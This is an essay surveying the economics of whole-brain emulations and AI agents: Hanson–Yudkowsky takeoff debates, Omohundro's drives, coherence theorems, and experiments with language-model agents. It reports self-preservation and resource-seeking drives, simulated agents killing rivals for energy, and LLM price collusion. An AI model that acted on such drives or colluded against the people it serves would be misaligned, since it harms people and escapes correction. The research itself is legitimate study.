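# Competition among emulated and artificial minds, and what it implies for growth and AI takeoff

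## Emulated minds, AI minds and the question of takeoff

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. The two main kinds are whole-brain emulations and AI systems. A whole-brain emulation (also "em" or "upload") copies a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would, while an AI system is produced by training rather than by copying a brain. A computer could duplicate either kind about as easily as any other large file. Since the early 1990s, a small group of economists, philosophers and AI theorists has tried to work out how competition among such copies would affect wages, values and economic growth. "Mind" here refers to what the software can do, and the economics does not depend on whether it feels anything.

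The economist Robin Hanson opened the discussion with a 1994 essay on uploads, followed by a 1998 growth model of an economy with machine workers and a 2016 book, *The Age of Em*. In late 2008 he debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, on the blog they shared, and the researcher Carl Shulman joined in. The debate's index on the web forum LessWrong also lists a rematch on stage in June 2011 and a 2013 book of the exchange. In 2010 Shulman described the superorganism, a group of related copies each ready to accept deletion for the group's shared aims.

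### What a whole-brain emulation is

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap written after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, introduced the terms the field still uses. It describes three steps. First, a machine scans a brain finely enough to show the connections between its cells. Software then turns the scan into an inventory of neurons and synapses (the junctions between them), with the properties of each. Finally, a computer simulates the brain over time by applying to each part a rule for how it responds to signals from its neighbours. Most people at the workshop thought the model would have to include at least the firing of single neurons, and perhaps the chemistry inside them. They put the required scanning resolution at 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

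Emulating a brain does not require a theory of thought. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared emulation to porting software. A programmer can move an old program to a new machine without understanding the program, so long as she understands the programming language. For a brain, the equivalent of understanding the language is having a good enough model of some small unit, such as a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells. If each unit is modelled well enough and the units are connected as they were in the original brain, the whole should behave like the original.

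Brain emulation depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. There must be a level below which the details don't matter, just as a computer's logic doesn't depend on the path of each electron. They concede that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such level. They also assume that a computer can compute whatever in the brain affects behaviour, and that an emulator can leave out most of the body.

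They measure success in levels. The lowest are a parts list and a complete scan of the brain. Next comes a model with brain-like activity such as sleep and waking, then one that behaves and learns as its species does, then one that keeps most of a particular individual's memories and skills. The highest levels are the ability to fill a social role such as a job, which is all the economic argument requires, the presence of experience, and identity with the original person. They left these highest levels mostly unexamined.

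### How a trained AI model differs

A language model begins as a network of simple units with random connection strengths. Training runs enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusts the strengths a little at a time until it predicts the next word well. Further rounds of training reinforce the answers and actions that its developers want. The resulting model may talk much like a person, but it is not a copy of a person's brain.

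Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use an example to distinguish emulation from simulation. A language model trained on somebody's diary will write convincingly in that person's style. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. They call the diary model a simulation because it matches only outputs. An emulation has to produce the same outputs by the same internal causes, and a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

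Commercial models learn from the writing of millions of people, which makes them much more capable than the diary model but doesn't move them across that line. Their training text includes a great deal about ambition, fatigue and fairness, but this gives less reason to expect human motives than copying a brain would.

### Why copying matters

Raising and training one contract lawyer takes 25 years. In Hanson's 1994 essay, a machine can copy an uploaded contract lawyer in a moment by reading out its brain state and writing it into new hardware. The copy is just as experienced as the original, and the two are identical until their experiences diverge. All the copies descended from one original form a lineage, and Hanson thought a single lineage might come to make up a large fraction of a profession.

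Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, explained how the supply of people holds back economic growth. Factories can quickly make more machines but not more people, and a worker with 1,000 machines produces little more than a worker with 500. If factories could also make substitutes for people, he argued, an economy that now doubles about every 15 years might double every month, or faster.

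The owner of the hardware can also pause a digital mind, restore it from a backup after an accident, speed it up by spending more, or delete it, none of which an employer can do to a human worker. Hanson assumed that cost would rise roughly in proportion to speed, up to perhaps ten million times the human rate. At 16 times the human rate, an emulation would live through a year in about 23 days. To illustrate deletion, Hanson imagines a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does one two-hour job, then all but one are ended, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. He remembers a leisurely life, although he and his copies spent nearly all their hours plumbing.

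Pay depends on the marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input. If a bakery with nine bakers makes 900 loaves a day and a tenth baker raises that to 960, the tenth baker's marginal product is 60 loaves. In a competitive market, the value of those 60 loaves, less the cost of the flour, sets the pay of every equally skilled baker. With a fixed number of ovens, each new baker adds less than the last. Similarly, adding copies of a digital mind is profitable as long as a copy's marginal product is worth more than its running cost, which is the cost of the hardware, energy and upkeep that keep it working.

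Economists call an economy Malthusian when population grows until income per head falls to the cost of staying alive. If a valley's harvest doubles, for example, the number of families also doubles, and each family eats no better than before. Hanson expected uploads to bring such conditions back, with wages close to the cost of running an upload. His argument assumes that enough of the minds involved, or their owners, behave somewhat like *Homo economicus*, the agent of simple economic models, who has consistent preferences, cares only about its own gain and makes no errors of reasoning.

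### Takeoff, foom and who ends up in charge

Takeoff means the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Writers describe it by its speed and by how widely it is shared. If AI spread through industry over thirty years, with hundreds of firms selling it, the takeoff would be slow and shared. "Foom" is a takeoff that is very fast and local. In the standard example, a laboratory's AI system improves its own design, which makes it better at improving itself, and within weeks the laboratory has outgrown the rest of the world.

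A foom could produce a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-maker that has the highest authority in the world and can prevent rivals. A world government with the only army would be a singleton, as would an AI that had disabled all its competitors. In a multipolar outcome, many separate powers or minds keep competing, as states do now.

A takeoff can be fast without being concentrated in one project, although the word "foom" tends to imply both. An economy that doubled every month would be growing at an unprecedented rate, but if thousands of firms rented out copies of many different minds, no one project would be ahead of everyone else. Hanson expects roughly this. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he gave a local takeoff, in which one project does get far ahead, more than zero probability but thought that Yudkowsky and others had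 overestimated it.

### Which kind came first

"If Uploads Come First" (1994) supposes that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest problems people ever face, so that computers would match the brain's computing power well before anybody could write the software. Brain emulation might then arrive before designed AI. In the 2019 interview, Hanson still thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, perhaps several. That now looks far too long. Language-model agents, which plan and act on a computer with little supervision, already do a good deal of paid work, while no one has yet emulated a mouse brain.

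Brain emulation is a much smaller field than AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original map of the worm *C. elegans* to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Recording brain activity has gone less well. By the autumn of 2025, no team had captured more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The closest recordings covered about 80 percent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half the nervous system in the worm.

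The fruit fly is well ahead on complete maps of an adult brain. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* puts the count at 166,700 neurons, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the map the largest of any brain to date. Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games.

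The neuroscientist Mineault (2026) reviewed these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game had overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw. Part of the difficulty is that the map gives the number of synapses between any two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes or how the cells behave electrically.

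That spring, the start-up Eon Systems had made a larger claim. It said it had connected an emulation of over 125,000 neurons to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Carboncopies, a foundation devoted to brain emulation, responded by asking for agreed success criteria. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest and called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress".

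Emulations should be judged against criteria because lifelike behaviour is poor evidence that they are faithful. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) and three colleagues at the University of Washington attached the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly and trained an artificial network to translate between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. The creature walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the walking could only have come from the training, and the team called the result "biologically meaningless".

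Comparing an emulation's neural activity, as well as its behaviour, with a living animal's gives better evidence. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a report from the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2026, described a model from the Janelia Research Campus that links each of a fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it. When the researchers prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, neurons running down from its brain showed activity similar to that in living flies. This is encouraging, but it covers one kind of behaviour in an animal with about half a million times fewer neurons than a person.

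Work on mice is larger in scale but further from emulation. The University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo (UEC 2025) announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. GeekWire reported that the team built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it models mouse cortex in general rather than the cortex of a particular mouse. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping one mouse's brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Better software has since reduced the cost of correction, at least for volumes of a cubic millimetre, where Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate that it costs about as much as imaging.

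IT之家's *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026) reported in December on the newest mouse experiment, in which the San Francisco start-up Exin connected Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 to a live mouse for three nights. The model chose sights and sounds, predicted the mouse's reaction, ran the trial and corrected its "digital twin" of the mouse. It ran 2,185 trials on the third night alone. Exin's chief executive said that the predictions improved each night, but that single responses and unfamiliar stimuli remain hard to predict. The twin is a simulation in the diary model's sense. Stanford researchers plan to build a similar twin of the human brain, with five years of data collection, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about whether this is feasible. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*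 says a true human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

### What carries over to today's AI

Hanson and Shulman worked out much of their economics for emulations, and some parts apply to AI models better than others. Hanson treated an emulation as a black box, so in the early period he analysed, nobody can merge two copies or take out a useful part. AI developers routinely retrain, shrink or specialise their models, and they can give every copy the same new training at once. Hanson's emulations also have wages, debts and a say in whether to make another copy, whereas an AI model is a product whose earnings go to a company.

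His remarks on price have held up better. He expected sellers of trained uploads to charge well above the cost of making another copy, as software firms do, to recover the cost of training. This reasoning applies even more strongly to AI companies, because an emulated adult is already educated, whereas a developer has to pay for everything a model learns.

| | Brain emulation | AI model in 2026 | Does it carry over? |
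|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Write a stored brain state to new hardware | Load the same trained parameters on more chips | Yes, and it is already routine |
| Human motives | Come with the scanned brain | Come from training text and developers' choices | Not by default |
| Ownership | Hanson's upload earns, borrows and agrees to copies | A company usually owns the model and takes the income | Cheap labour does; the copy's own bargaining does not |
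| Training cost against running cost | Scanning is the main outlay; the adult is already trained | Large outlay on training, small cost per extra copy | Yes, more strongly |
| Learning on the job | Each copy keeps learning, and its lessons stay with it | Parameters usually stay fixed in use; notes help, and retraining can update every copy | Only in part |

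## Whether digital minds would act as rational, self-interested agents

A digital mind could meet some of the assumptions behind *Homo economicus* and fail others. Hanson (2008), in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, listed the assumptions economists make about people when they have no reason to be more realistic. Economists then assume that people are identical, live forever, know everything, make no mental mistakes and have stable, selfish, material desires, and that nobody gets away with breaking a deal. He compared this to physicists treating masses as points and surfaces as frictionless.

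Four of these assumptions matter most for competition among digital minds: consistent preferences, concern only for oneself, unlimited calculation and perfect enforcement of deals. Preferences are consistent if they fit a single ranking, so a mind that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Consistent preferences need not be selfish. A relief worker who ranks every outcome by the number of lives saved has consistent preferences. A selfish person can also be inconsistent, for example by vowing on Friday to stop gambling and returning to the casino on Saturday. Nor does consistency require unlimited calculation. A chess program always ranks wins above draws and draws above losses, but in most positions it can't work out the best move.

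Economists treat enforcement as part of the agent's environment, not as a trait of the agent. Without it, two selfish agents who reason flawlessly may fail to trade, because one has to pay first and nothing stops the other from keeping the money.

Competition requires only scarcity and differing aims. Suppose one charity fights malaria, another builds schools, and both want to run copies of the same AI model on a cluster that has room for only a thousand. Neither charity wants anything for itself, but they still bid against each other because a chip that is planning schools can't also search for drugs. The price rises until one of them would rather spend its money elsewhere. An economist who saw only the bids couldn't distinguish the charities from two profit-seeking firms. If both charities had the same aim, they would have no reason to bid against each other and would use each chip where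 it did the most good.

Predicting how an AI will act also doesn't require settling whether it really wants anything. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, treats words such as "goal" and "fear" as harmless metaphors, because a system that can carry out complex plans for an objective will act as if it had goals and fears.

### Omohundro's argument

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whose company was trying to build self-improving software, made the best-known case that machines will come to resemble the economists' agent. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, granted that *Homo economicus* describes humans badly but predicted that it would describe AI systems much better. This agent has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is, and a separate probability distribution, which records how likely the agent thinks each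 outcome is. It chooses the action that maximises expected utility, which it calculates by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that action and adding up the results.

Earlier theorists had started from axioms that a rational agent ought to accept. Omohundro didn't think anyone could assume that a complicated AI system would obey them, so he argued from what a system loses when it isn't fully rational. Such a system has what he called vulnerabilities, situations in which it uses up resources and gets nothing it values in return.

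His simplest example is a circle of preferences among three Californian cities, and putting prices on it gives what philosophers call a money pump. An agent has a flat in Palo Alto and $100. It would rather live in San Francisco than in Palo Alto, rather in Berkeley than in San Francisco, and rather in Palo Alto than in Berkeley. Each preference is strong enough that the agent will pay $10 to act on it. A dealer with flats in all three cities offers a series of swaps:

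1. The agent pays $10 to move from Palo Alto to San Francisco and has $90.
2. It pays $10 to move on to Berkeley and has $80.
3. It pays $10 to move back to Palo Alto and has $70.

Each swap moves the agent to a place it prefers, but after three swaps it is back in its old flat with $30 less. It spends its last $10 on the tenth swap. No utility function can describe this agent's preferences, because it would have to assign San Francisco a higher number than Palo Alto, Berkeley a higher number than San Francisco, and Palo Alto a higher number than Berkeley, so Palo Alto's number would have to be higher than itself.

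Inconsistent beliefs also cost an agent money. If an agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 percent chance of no rain, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 on the two tickets and collects $1 whether or not it rains.

Evolution and markets select against irrational behavior only in situations that come up. Omohundro remembered a bird that attacked its reflection in his family's shiny car bumper for hours, and came back every day for a month. Birds had not evolved around shiny bumpers, so evolution had not removed this mistake. He argued that a self-improving system would search its own design for every possible weakness, including those that no rival had found. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) adds that the system has an incentive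 to remove its irrationalities if doing so does not take too many resources. Perfect consistency takes computing power, so a system that follows his reasoning would keep any flaw whose repair would take more resources than it was worth.

An agent doesn't have to be selfish to protect itself and seek resources. Almost any aim, whether it concerns money, chess or world peace, is easier to achieve with more matter, energy, space and time, and an agent that has been switched off achieves nothing. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, concluded that advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. If Omohundro is right, an agent working for world peace would compete for chips and electricity as hard as one working for its own bank balance. Economists could then model both as self-interested and correctly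 predict how they would bid for resources, although the two would use those resources very differently.

All this assumes that a system wants to redesign itself and is able to. Salib's title denies that it would want to, and Omohundro himself saw a reason for it to hesitate, since a change that subtly altered its goals would ruin its whole future as judged by its current goals. He still expected such systems to change themselves, but only after careful self-study.

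### What the theorems leave open

Omohundro claimed that an agent with no vulnerabilities must maximise expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that anyone has proved this. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, went through the results that AI safety writers usually cite. The main one, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's choices fit the maximising of expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

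- **Completeness:** of any two options, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when the same chance of some third option is mixed into both.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

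Exploitation is not part of the theorem. Betting arguments like the one about rain do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The stronger claim seems to have begun with Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007). Thornley finds that its derivation skips completeness and continuity; an agent can avoid circular preferences and still lack a complete ranking of its options.

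Thornley illustrates an incomplete ranking with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but it may well not, and Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Someone with such a gap seems open to exploitation. She could swap the egg for the album, which she likes no less, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, which she likes no less than the album. She would then be plainly worse off than when she had the egg and the dollar.

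She can protect herself by never accepting anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg, she refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. She never has to act against a preference or fill the gap in her preferences. Thornley shows that this policy works in general for agents whose strict preferences are transitive, who know in advance which trades are coming and who can reason backwards from the last one. He adds that the most careful money-pump arguments for the other three conditions, in a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, assume completeness.

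I think Thornley's objection is right about the theorems, but it does little to undermine the economics of copying.

 

An owner deciding whether to run another copy compares two sums of money, which can always be ranked. The objection matters more for predictions about what a very capable AI would do with its power, since many of those predictions rest on the claim that it must maximise something.

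The claim that a system maximises utility can also be too weak to predict its behaviour. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, argued that consistency alone doesn't make a system pursue goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent, because some utility function ranks exactly that history highest. A vending machine that takes coins and dispenses nothing can be described as maximising the coins it takes. Even the agent circling between its three flats maximises utility if its utility function covers whole histories and ranks going in circles highest. To predict anything, a forecaster must also assume that the system cares about outcomes such as money, finished tasks or territory.

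Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that the arguments still establish a pressure towards such behaviour, if not a necessity. Training supplies some of the missing premise. If developers reward finished tasks, a system that wanders in circles scores poorly, so training tends to remove that behaviour. But like evolution in Omohundro's story of the bird, it corrects the mistakes that come up during training and can leave others in place, so experiments have to establish how consistent a trained model is.

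Omohundro's argument is harder to apply to emulations. A faithful copy of a person's brain would have that person's temptations, loyalties and confusions, and an early emulation couldn't edit them out. Hanson, debating Yudkowsky in *True Sources of Disagreement* and the posts that followed it, expected emulations to shed much of their biological inheritance but still rely heavily on the inherited human mind. Omohundro noted that people behave irrationally mostly in situations that were rare while humans evolved. Waking up as one of a thousand copies is such a situation, so human habits may serve emulations worse than they serve biological humans.

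### The exchange of December 2008

In a post of 8 December 2008, Yudkowsky tried to identify the real source of his disagreement with Hanson. He settled on the "opaque agents" in Hanson's analyses, black boxes that resemble people but are more numerous and cost less to build, teach and run. Yudkowsky expected the important changes to happen inside the box, through larger brains, redesigned software and faster thought. He argued that counting agents is a poor guide to such changes. A chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees don't equal one human, and ten thousand researchers working for a year can't replace a hundred working for a century.

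Hanson had objected earlier that Yudkowsky relied on abstractions nobody had vetted. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson's growth model was just as untested in a world of machine minds, and compared it with a simple growth equation. In the comments, Hanson wrote that thousands of specialists had spent decades vetting models of economic growth and were the best judges. Yudkowsky doubted that their training helped much here, since all their experience was with humans. Hanson also denied ignoring speed, since he had written about whole communities of fast emulations. He added that any model of minds usable for forecasting has to leave out detail, and asked which excess human detail Yudkowsky thought economists had kept.

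He developed that question the next day in "Are AIs Homo Economicus?". People usually complain that economic models contain too little humanity, so Hanson found it odd to hear that they contain too much. He wrote that economists "can't usually tell if the agents in their models are AIs or human", at least to a first approximation. He thought the useful question was which omissions would mislead most, and suggested adding that AIs, like emulations, could copy themselves, save backups and run at different speeds. They might also trade parts of minds, or let others inspect their workings to prove that they meant to keep a promise. But he cautioned that a mind could move its self-deception back into the process that forms its beliefs, so inspectors might need a record of where the beliefs came from.

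Yudkowsky had written that if humans were truly selfish, the economy would collapse or at least need vastly more policing. Hanson replied that economists understand quite well how selfish creatures cooperate, and that the extra policing would be moderate.

Yudkowsky conceded a good deal in his answer. Leaving redesign aside, he wrote, "AIs are more like economic agents than humans are". His remark about selfishness was about creatures with short human attention spans, who can't keep watch on everyone they employ. An AI that could monitor all its investments at once and read its advisers' source code would have far less trouble with cheating. This made him more worried for humans, because such AIs might agree to exclude them. He thought Hanson's models still left out an AI that enlarges its own brain and rewrites its own software, with much steeper returns than adding workers or speeding them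 up.

Hanson thought his models already accounted for this. Economists assume that every kind of product can improve, and they have detailed models of how. He saw bigger hardware and better software as improvements in the mind parts that AIs could buy or sell. The two of them had already been debating how easily such parts improve and how much a better part adds to a mind's productivity.

That reply includes redesign in the economic model but doesn't estimate how large its effect will be. The returns to a better mind part are an assumption of the model. If they are modest, the model will produce Hanson's world, and if they are steep, it may produce Yudkowsky's. Calling redesign a trade also assumes that somebody sells the better part, but a laboratory could improve a mind without a market by keeping a better component for its own next model. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about rationality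 than their quarrel suggests, since neither thought that AIs would fit the economic model worse than people do.

### Markets with irrational traders

A market can also look rational when the traders in it are not. Armen Alchian argued this about firms in 1950. In his example, thousands of drivers leave Chicago on roads chosen at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be tomorrow, although no driver planned anything. Similarly, the firms that survive are those that happen to make a profit, and they look as if they had calculated how to make one.

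Gary Becker extended the idea to consumers in 1962. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes his finding that people who choose at random within their budgets still buy less of a good on average when its price rises. For example, someone with $12 who picks at random how many loaves of bread to buy can afford up to six at $2 each, and will buy three on average. At $3 each he can afford only four, and the average falls to two.

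Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, carried this much further by replacing the human traders in a laboratory market with programs that named random prices. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the set-up. Twelve traders, split into buyers and sellers, used a double auction, in which buyers post bids and sellers post offers at any time and a trade happens when the two meet. Buyers were given only their own value for a unit, and sellers only their own cost. The programs drew whole numbers between 1 and 200. One version could trade at a loss, while the other's only restriction was that it could not name a price that would lose money.

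Allocative efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieves. If a buyer values a unit at $100 and it costs the seller $60, their trade creates a gain of $40, however they split it. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average efficiencies, in percent, for five markets with different supply and demand:

| Market | Random traders, losses allowed | Random traders, no losses | Human traders |
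|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Second | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Third | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Fourth | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| Fifth | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |

The restricted programs matched business students in almost every market and beat them in the fifth, even though they had no memory or strategy and didn't try to maximise anything. Sunder recalls that he and Gode assumed a bug was responsible and spent months looking for it. The explanation was statistical. Buyers who value the good highly can bid high, and sellers with low costs can accept less, so both tend to trade early, and trades between them create the largest gains.

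Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to the market's rules. Gode and Sunder described the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, point out that no real market could impose it, because a buyer may have more money than the good is worth to her, and the organisers don't know what it is worth to her. The trader has to refuse bad deals herself, which is a small piece of rationality. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* likewise finds that the programs accept only what improves their position, even though they don't maximise anything. Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices settled down. In their simulations, the typical spread of prices within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 for human traders.

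Other work finds further limits to this result. According to *Fools Rush In* (2019), Dave Cliff showed in 1997 that random traders reach human levels of efficiency only if supply and demand respond about equally strongly to price. Programs that adjusted their profit margins to recent trades did well in the other cases too. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that random traders' profits strayed further from the theoretical pattern than humans' did. Ladley reports that efficiency falls when random traders trade in several linked markets, and that slightly modified random traders have been used to model price bubbles and crashes.

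In an economy of digital minds, it is safer to predict which uses will get the hardware than who will end up rich. The first prediction can hold even if many minds act foolishly, provided that somebody turns down losing deals, while the second depends on how well each mind bargains. An owner can provide the necessary discipline by no longer running any copy that earns less than it costs to run, even if the copy itself is generous, confused or indifferent to money, but that discipline is lost if the owner is willing to subsidise losses.

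## What AI agents do when they compete and trade

Agents built on language models now haggle, set prices and run shops, mostly in simulations, so researchers can check how closely they resemble the agent in economic models. When a model competes hard, there are at least three possible explanations. Its prompt, the written text it works under, may include an instruction to maximise profit. Its training may have rewarded winning, so that it competes even when nobody asks it to. Or it may have a lasting aim of its own, such as staying in operation, which it would pursue under any instructions. An owner can quickly rewrite a prompt, and a developer can train the next version differently, but every copy of a model would share a lasting aim, and changing the prompt would not remove it.

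### Consistency of preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions with the order swapped and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

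They then looked for a single set of utilities that would explain all the answers. Their statistical model gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the language model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ, the standard normal distribution function, turns the gap between the means into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. The larger the language model, the better such utilities predicted its choices.

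Circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's agent with the three flats, became rare as models got larger. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1 percent. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility.

The models were less consistent when they answered freely. When asked which painting they would save from a museum fire, for example, even the largest named the option with their own highest utility only a little over 60 percent of the time. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger sums later fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's choices tend to. An agent with such a curve might divide the value of any sum by 1 + 0.2 × the number of months it has to wait. It would prefer $1,000 today to $1,150 next month, because the later sum is worth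 only $958 to it. But it would prefer $1,150 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, and would change its mind when the twelve months were up. *Homo economicus* would never reverse its preference this way. Mazeika and colleagues did not test for such reversals, though the curve implies them. They stress that a hyperbolic curve gives the distant future considerable weight.

These were also one-word answers to hypothetical questions, and that format can hide gaps in a model's preferences. The owner in Thornley's example, who can't rank the Fabergé egg against the wedding album, would have to pick one anyway. A model that always chose the first option would look indifferent between the two once the researchers averaged over both orders.

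### Survival when energy runs out

Preferences mean more when acting on them has consequences, even if only inside a simulation. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models into a grid world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents competing for resources. An agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay put, and it dies if it runs out. It can also share energy, attack a neighbour or use 150 units to produce offspring. The researchers gave the agents no goal, but the prompt warned them that they could die and told them they could "attack and kill" others for their energy.

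When energy was plentiful, agents running GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. The harshest test gave two agents 20 units of energy each and no food, so killing the other could extend an agent's survival by at most about 20 steps. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials and the two Gemini models in 50 percent, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 percent of trials.

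Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as a survival instinct, but their results give reasons for doubt. When they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 percent. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model. If so, a change as large as five attacks to one would happen by chance about 8 percent of the time.

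In another test, the prompt told agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a poison zone and warned them that stepping on the poison would soon kill them. GPT-4o obeyed a third of the time, though it always obeyed when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed, even when the path was poisoned. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed to stay alive in half of another set of trials, so if it has a drive to survive, an instruction can override it.

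### Bargaining with real goods

In December 2025 Anthropic let its Claude models trade on behalf of 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then bargained with a $100 budget and no further human input. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the goods.

The company ran four versions of the market, three of them purely for study. In two of the four, it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Across items that sold at least twice, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The people with the weaker agent didn't seem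 to notice. Fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku, on a seven-point scale where 4 was the fair midpoint.

Some people told their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no statistically significant effect on prices once the analysis accounted for those people's higher asking prices. The model's skill mattered much more than such instructions. Gode and Sunder had shown that a market can capture nearly all the gains from trade even when traders act at random, and *Project Deal* adds that skill helps determine who gets those gains. The participants were colleagues with little at stake, though, and a market of firms trying to exploit one another might look very different.

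*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source environment from Microsoft for studying trade between agents under controlled conditions. Simulated customers and businesses search, negotiate and make payments, and researchers can measure the gains from trade and how easily one side manipulates the other.

### Keeping prices high without an agreement

Rival sellers all do better if none of them cuts prices, but each is tempted to. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested how models handle this temptation, and updated the results in August 2026. Two firms sell similar products at a unit cost of 1, and a model sets each firm's price for 300 rounds. After every round it sees both prices and its own sales and profit. The models can't exchange messages, and neither knows that its rival is a computer. Leaving out changes of currency unit,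 the first firm sells

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

units at price p₁ when its rival charges p₂, and its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. If both firms charge 1.92, the price a monopolist owning both would choose, each earns 33.75 a round. A firm that drops to 1.65 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns about 41 and leaves the rival with about 20. In a single round, this temptation would push both prices down to 1.47, the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing only its own price.

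| | Price | Profit per firm per round |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of a single round | 1.47 | 22.29 |
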